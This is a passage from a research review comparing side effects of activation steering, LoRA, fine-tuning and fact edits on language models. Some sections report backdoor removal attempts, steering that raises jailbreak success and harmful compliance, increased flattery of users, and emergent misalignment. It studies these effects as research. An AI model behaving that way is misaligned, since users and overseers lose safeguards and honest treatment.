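Yang and colleagues built a test suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods include activation steering, LoRA, supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. The task is the same as in AxBench, and a judge model again rates how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects.

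| Area | Metrics | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | fluency; relevance to the instruction | written |
| Knowledge and language understanding | MMLU; SuperGLUE | multiple choice |
| Maths and exact instructions | the easiest MATH problems; IFEval | written |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | multiple choice |
| Social bias | BBQ, on ambiguous and on clear questions | multiple choice |
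| Refusals | unsafe answers to harmful requests; refusals of harmless ones | written |

The damage on each metric is the drop from the unsteered model's score, as a fraction of the metric's range. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven:

$$d_j = \frac{\text{unsteered}_j - \text{steered}_j}{\text{range}_j}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

The sign flips for metrics such as bias, where lower is better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 out of 2 and a fall in MATH accuracy from 60 to 50 percent both count as 0.1.

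No activation steering method beat AxBench-style prompting on both concept rating and side effects. Some steering methods raised the concept rating more than the prompts did, but all of those had larger composite side effects. All-layer PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

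This result does not show that prompting is better for every purpose. Someone who needs a concept to be very prominent may accept the extra damage from steering, since a prompt has no strength setting to increase. But most of the steering methods had 14 available strengths, so they had many chances to outperform a single fixed prompt.

Weighting all eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting stayed unbeaten in over 99.8 percent of the sets on both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89 percent on the 2B model and 92 percent on the 9B model. A user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

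AxBench rates only fluency and relevance, so it probably misses most of the damage. All-layer PSR lowered the 9B model's relevance by about 0.10 of the range and its fluency by 0.05. A composite loss of 0.12 over eleven metrics totals about 1.3, so the other nine must have worsened by about 0.13 each on average. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of concepts, but it suggests that knowledge, maths, bias and safety worsened at least as much as fluency and relevance.

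On the 9B model, methods that did badly on one metric tended to do badly on most others. The exception was refusal of harmless requests, which had little or negative correlation with most other metrics and so needs its own test. On the 2B model, the method rankings agreed less across metrics. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the model fails many of the harder questions even without steering, so steering can't lower its scores much.

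### One layer against several

The most detailed figures cover relevance and fluency on 50 concepts, with each method set to the strength that gave it the best overall score. The table shows the changes for English instructions, in points on the 0-to-2 scales.

| Method | Layers changed | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
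|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Difference in means | one | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| PSR | one | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| PSR | all | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | four | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | all | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

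On both models, all-layer PSR produced more of the concept than one-layer PSR and lost less relevance and fluency. Turning the all-layer version down to match the one-layer effect would normally reduce its side effects further. The premise that a smaller change does less damage therefore fails here. *Steer Like the LLM* found a similar pattern when it held coherence equal, with a weaker effect from changing one layer.

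One-layer PSR did more damage than the all-layer version, probably because a vector at one layer has to produce the whole effect. On the 2B model, one-layer PSR did best at twice the strength of the all-layer version, and that is also where its damage was greatest. On the 9B model, both versions did best at the same strength, and the difference in damage was smaller.

The number of layers changed still predicts damage poorly. Four methods happened to have almost the same effect on the 9B model, so their side effects are easy to compare.

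| Method, 9B model | Layers changed | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | one | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | four | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| ReFT-r1 | one | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| HyperSteer | one | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from the model's activations and a description of the concept. LoReFT changed four layers and did about as much damage as PSR, which changed one. ReFT-r1 also changed only one layer, but lost more than twice as much relevance as any of the others.

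FLAS changes one layer by moving its activations in several small steps. On the 2B model, its concept gain was 1.06, close to the 1.08 for LoRA in four layers, but it lost over twice as much relevance and five times as much fluency. The supervised fine-tuning results on the 9B model give the premise some support, since fine-tuning had about the same effect as LoRA but lost nearly three times as much relevance.

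That last comparison is weak, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for only 20 concepts to save computation, and only 15 of those were usable in this test for the 9B model and 13 for the 2B model. The choice of layer may also have disadvantaged the one-layer methods. They all acted at layer 20, about halfway up the 9B model but more than three quarters of the way up the 2B model. In AxBench, difference-in-means steering worked clearly better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20. Some of the damage from one-layer PSR on the 2B model may therefore come from a poor choice of layer, and the 9B figures are the fairer test.

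Both models belong to the same family, and the judge is only moderately reliable. AxBench compared the same kind of judge with five human raters and found that its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.57). Small differences in the tables therefore mean little, but the fluency gap between the two versions of PSR on the 2B model is too large to dismiss as noise in the judge's ratings.

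### Unfamiliar prompts

People often use a vector on kinds of prompts it wasn't tuned on. When Yang and colleagues moved from English to their four other test languages without changing the strength, the intended effect mostly persisted, but the side effects grew. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. On the 9B model, 14 of 15 reduced relevance more and 10 reduced fluency more. These losses are measured against the unsteered model in the same language, so Gemma's weaker Korean can't explain the difference.

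On the 2B model, the difference-in-means vector had a concept gain of 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but its relevance loss rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only the concept gain would have missed these side effects. Prompting had smaller side effects, with relevance loss rising from 0.11 to 0.20 and almost no loss of fluency. One-layer PSR was an exception on the 2B model, where both its damage and its effect fell slightly.

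*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on altered prompts in the same language. It adds a vector at one layer, with a strength that is chosen once and kept fixed. Each combination of method and model must then pass tests of control over the behaviour, preserved general ability and robustness to altered prompts. On questions about refusing requests, the paper reports results for two methods on four models. Of these eight combinations, none passed the control test, four passed the ability test and one passed the robustness test.

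A vector can fail the first test and still have an effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the average probability of the wanted answer from 0.65 to 0.77 but failed because the test also requires a high final probability and little variation between inputs.

The robustness verdicts say less than they seem to. The score is the probability of the wanted answer on altered prompts divided by the probability on plain ones:

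$$\text{retention} = \frac{p_{\text{altered}}}{p_{\text{plain}}}$$

Only the worst alteration counts, and in all eight cases that was Base64, an encoding that turns the question into a string of letters and digits. With Base64, the probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. For CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ratio was 0.51/0.77, or 66 percent. CAA on Gemma-7B passed with 0.48/0.58, or 83 percent, but only because the vector had so little effect on plain prompts that Base64 could not reduce it much.

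The model may also have failed to decode the question, in which case the drop is unrelated to steering. Adding a role to the prompt is a more realistic alteration, and its effects varied. It lowered the probability for CAA from 0.78 to 0.67 on hallucination questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and raised it from 0.75 to 0.86 on refusal questions with Llama-2-13B-Chat.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

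Results for one-layer steering are more favourable on the ability test in FaithSteer-BENCH, although its benchmarks are all multiple choice. CAA passed the test on all four models, and on the Llama models it often left accuracy on general benchmarks almost unchanged. Two methods that take their vector from a principal component (the direction in which activations vary most) harmed accuracy more consistently.

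*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, warns that such benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The team tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction used in earlier work to detect backdoors did no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model.

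It is easy to see how a benchmark could miss this. A multiple-choice test usually reads off the probabilities of a few answers at a single position. A written answer needs hundreds of tokens, steering usually acts on every one of them, and each flawed token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that steering gives every new token a 0.5 percent chance of derailing the answer, and that the model never recovers. It would spoil one in 200 answers of a single token, but 63 percent of answers that are 200 tokens long:

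$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Real models may recover from some errors, which would make the gap smaller. Still, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model writes as well as before. Five of the eleven side-effect metrics in SteerScope are also multiple choice, so its composite score may understate the damage to written answers.

### Safety and social behaviour

Some side effects leave the answers fluent and accurate but change how the model treats people. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to change refusals, bias or hallucination, and measured what else changed across 18 datasets. They summarise the unintended changes Δ on the n datasets outside the target as

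$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \Delta_d^2}$$

Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If two of four scores change by +10 and −10 points and the others don't change, the average change is zero but E is 7.1. Improvements also count as side effects, so a high E means the model changed in unplanned ways, which may not all be bad.

The largest side effects were on moral and political judgement and on social behaviour, such as flattering the user, favouring certain brands or prolonging a conversation. These effects exceeded 10 points on Llama and reached about 5 points on the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2 points. The reasoning tests are multiple choice, so the same warning applies. In the worst case, a measure of social behaviour fell by 76 percent. Steering that changed refusals often affected moral judgement too, which dropped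 by up to 26 percent.

The direction of a side effect can depend on the model. When Siu and colleagues steered models away from answers that contradict the given text, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's moved to the right. Across all their tests of steering against hallucination, the political shifts ranged from 28 percent left to 25 percent right. Developers therefore have to check a method again on each new model.

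Two of the five methods, ACE and DIM, allow a rough comparison of one layer with all layers. Both start from a difference in means, but ACE acts at one layer and DIM at every layer. Each number in the table is the intended improvement divided by E, so higher is better, and a negative number means the target behaviour itself got worse.

| Aim and model | ACE, one layer | DIM, all layers |
|---|---|---|
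| Less bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 |
| Less bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Less bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 |
| Less hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 |
| Less hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Less hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 |

All-layer steering worked better against bias on every model. Against hallucination, changing one layer worked clearly better on Qwen, the two methods were about equal on Llama, and neither worked on Gemma. The methods differ in what they do to the activations, so the number of layers may not explain these results. They give no evidence, however, that changing one layer is generally safer.

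A vector with a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's protection against misuse. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited CAA across model families and sizes. Steering consistently changed how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) succeeded, and the change was larger for simple, template-based attacks. *STR* (2026) cites a finding that steering with harmless data about compliance or formatting can make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Someone who steers a public chatbot towards tidier formatting therefore has reason to repeat its safety tests.

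### Damage from fine-tuning and fact edits

Fine-tuning also has side effects. The best known is forgetting, a loss of ability on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, which Sun and colleagues saw in Mistral-7B. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less fair and weakened their safeguards against toxic text.

Training fewer layers did not clearly reduce forgetting in *Aletheia* (Saket, 2026), which compared LoRA in every layer with LoRA in only the half of the layers that had the largest gradients. The ten models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and each was trained for 200 steps on general instructions. Accuracy on 200 MMLU questions changed by an average of −0.2 points with LoRA in every layer and 0.0 points with LoRA in half of them. Training half the layers gave higher accuracy in five models, lower in three and the same in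 two, with no difference larger than about two points.

This is poor evidence either way. The training was so short that there was almost no forgetting for the smaller change to prevent. The test also looks faulty in places. Even before training, three of the models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. One of them was Llama-3.1-70B, which is far more capable than that score suggests.

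Narrow training can also cause broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave more harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This raises the question of whether a small enough change to the model would contain the damage.

Restricting a change to one layer doesn't seem to prevent broad side effects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training a rank-one adapter at a single layer is enough to make a model misbehave across many subjects. Like Astra's edit against looping, such an adapter can push along only one fixed direction.

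Even a small change, such as adding a plain steering vector, can have broad effects. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* trained a vector on one example to make a model write a piece of harmful code. Adding the vector also made harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions more likely. The later layers receive the altered activations whatever the question is about, and a direction that makes one harmful answer more likely may do so by changing something much more general.

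*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single fact edit with ROME, which changes one matrix in one layer, could make a model collapse, sharply raising its perplexity and causing it to fail ordinary benchmarks. Fact edits are meant to alter one answer and leave the rest alone. When the facts were hard to edit, nearly all the methods tested caused a collapse after a few edits in a row.

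Later work attributes ROME's collapses largely to a flaw in its code. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced them to an inconsistency in how the code calculated the edit, which could make it divide by a number close to zero. Dividing by 0.01 instead of 1 makes an edit a hundred times as large. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) corrected the inconsistency and no longer saw the model collapse, even over long sequences of edits. One-layer edits are therefore less dangerous than the first results suggested. The number of changed layers is still a poor measure of risk, because an edit to a single matrix can be any size.

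### Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to lower the steering strength, but this generally weakens the intended effect too. In SteerScope, some weak settings even improved the model's scores on unrelated tests. On the 2B model, a few concept vectors slightly raised MMLU accuracy, and the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. The side effect therefore seems to depend on what the vector represents as well as on the steering strength.

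Lowering a vector's strength can produce different effects, not just weaker ones, as Hewitt showed with his artificial four-task vector. That is a reason to repeat the side-effect tests at the strength in use.

Siu and colleagues limit side effects by rejecting settings in advance. For each layer and strength, they compare the next-token probabilities with and without steering on ordinary instructions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

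$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

They discard any setting with an average above 0.1. If a model was evenly split between two tokens, steering that shifted the split to 70/30 would score 0.09 and pass, while a shift to 75/25 would score 0.14 and fail. Without this filter, steering to reduce hallucination or change refusals was more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled. The filter needs no labelled data for the side effects, so adding it to a layer sweep takes little extra work. However, it measures only one token per prompt, so it could miss damage that builds up over a long answer.

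Conditional steering leaves most inputs alone. The model's activations h on the prompt are compared with a stored condition vector c, and the steering applies only if the two are similar enough:

$$x \leftarrow \begin{cases} x + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The benefit of steering only when a condition is met depends on how accurate the condition is. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 10 points on the prompts it is applied to. If the condition correctly triggers steering on 5 percent of all prompts and wrongly on another 2 percent, average accuracy across all prompts falls by 0.7 points, but accuracy on the steered prompts still falls by the full 10.

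In Siu and colleagues' tests, conditional steering was about as effective on refusals as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. On hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three settings, with only minor side effects. It did worse on bias because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary instructions, and the condition switched steering on when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering still had side effects in Llama-3.1-8B, where using it against answers that contradict the given text made the model far more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

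Varying the strength by token, as PSR does, is a finer version of the same idea. The evidence for it at one layer is mixed. On the 9B model, one-layer PSR lost about a third as much relevance as ReFT-r1, which adds its vector at a constant strength, for nearly the same effect. On the 2B model, PSR had a slightly larger effect than ReFT-r1 but lost almost twice as much relevance and fluency. Because the two methods also train their vectors differently, these results don't isolate the effect of varying the strength. *Steer Like the LLM* also compared PSR with a constant vector trained in the same way. On the 9B model, varying the strength made little difference at one layer and helped more when all layers were steered, so it may be more useful for many-layer steering.

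A more ambitious approach is to change the model so that steering does less harm. *STR* trains a replacement for part of the network, using examples of behaviour that steering should leave alone, then freezes the replacement and fits the steering vector to it. This can only protect behaviour that someone thought to include in the examples, so it could miss unexpected side effects such as emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers who found it.
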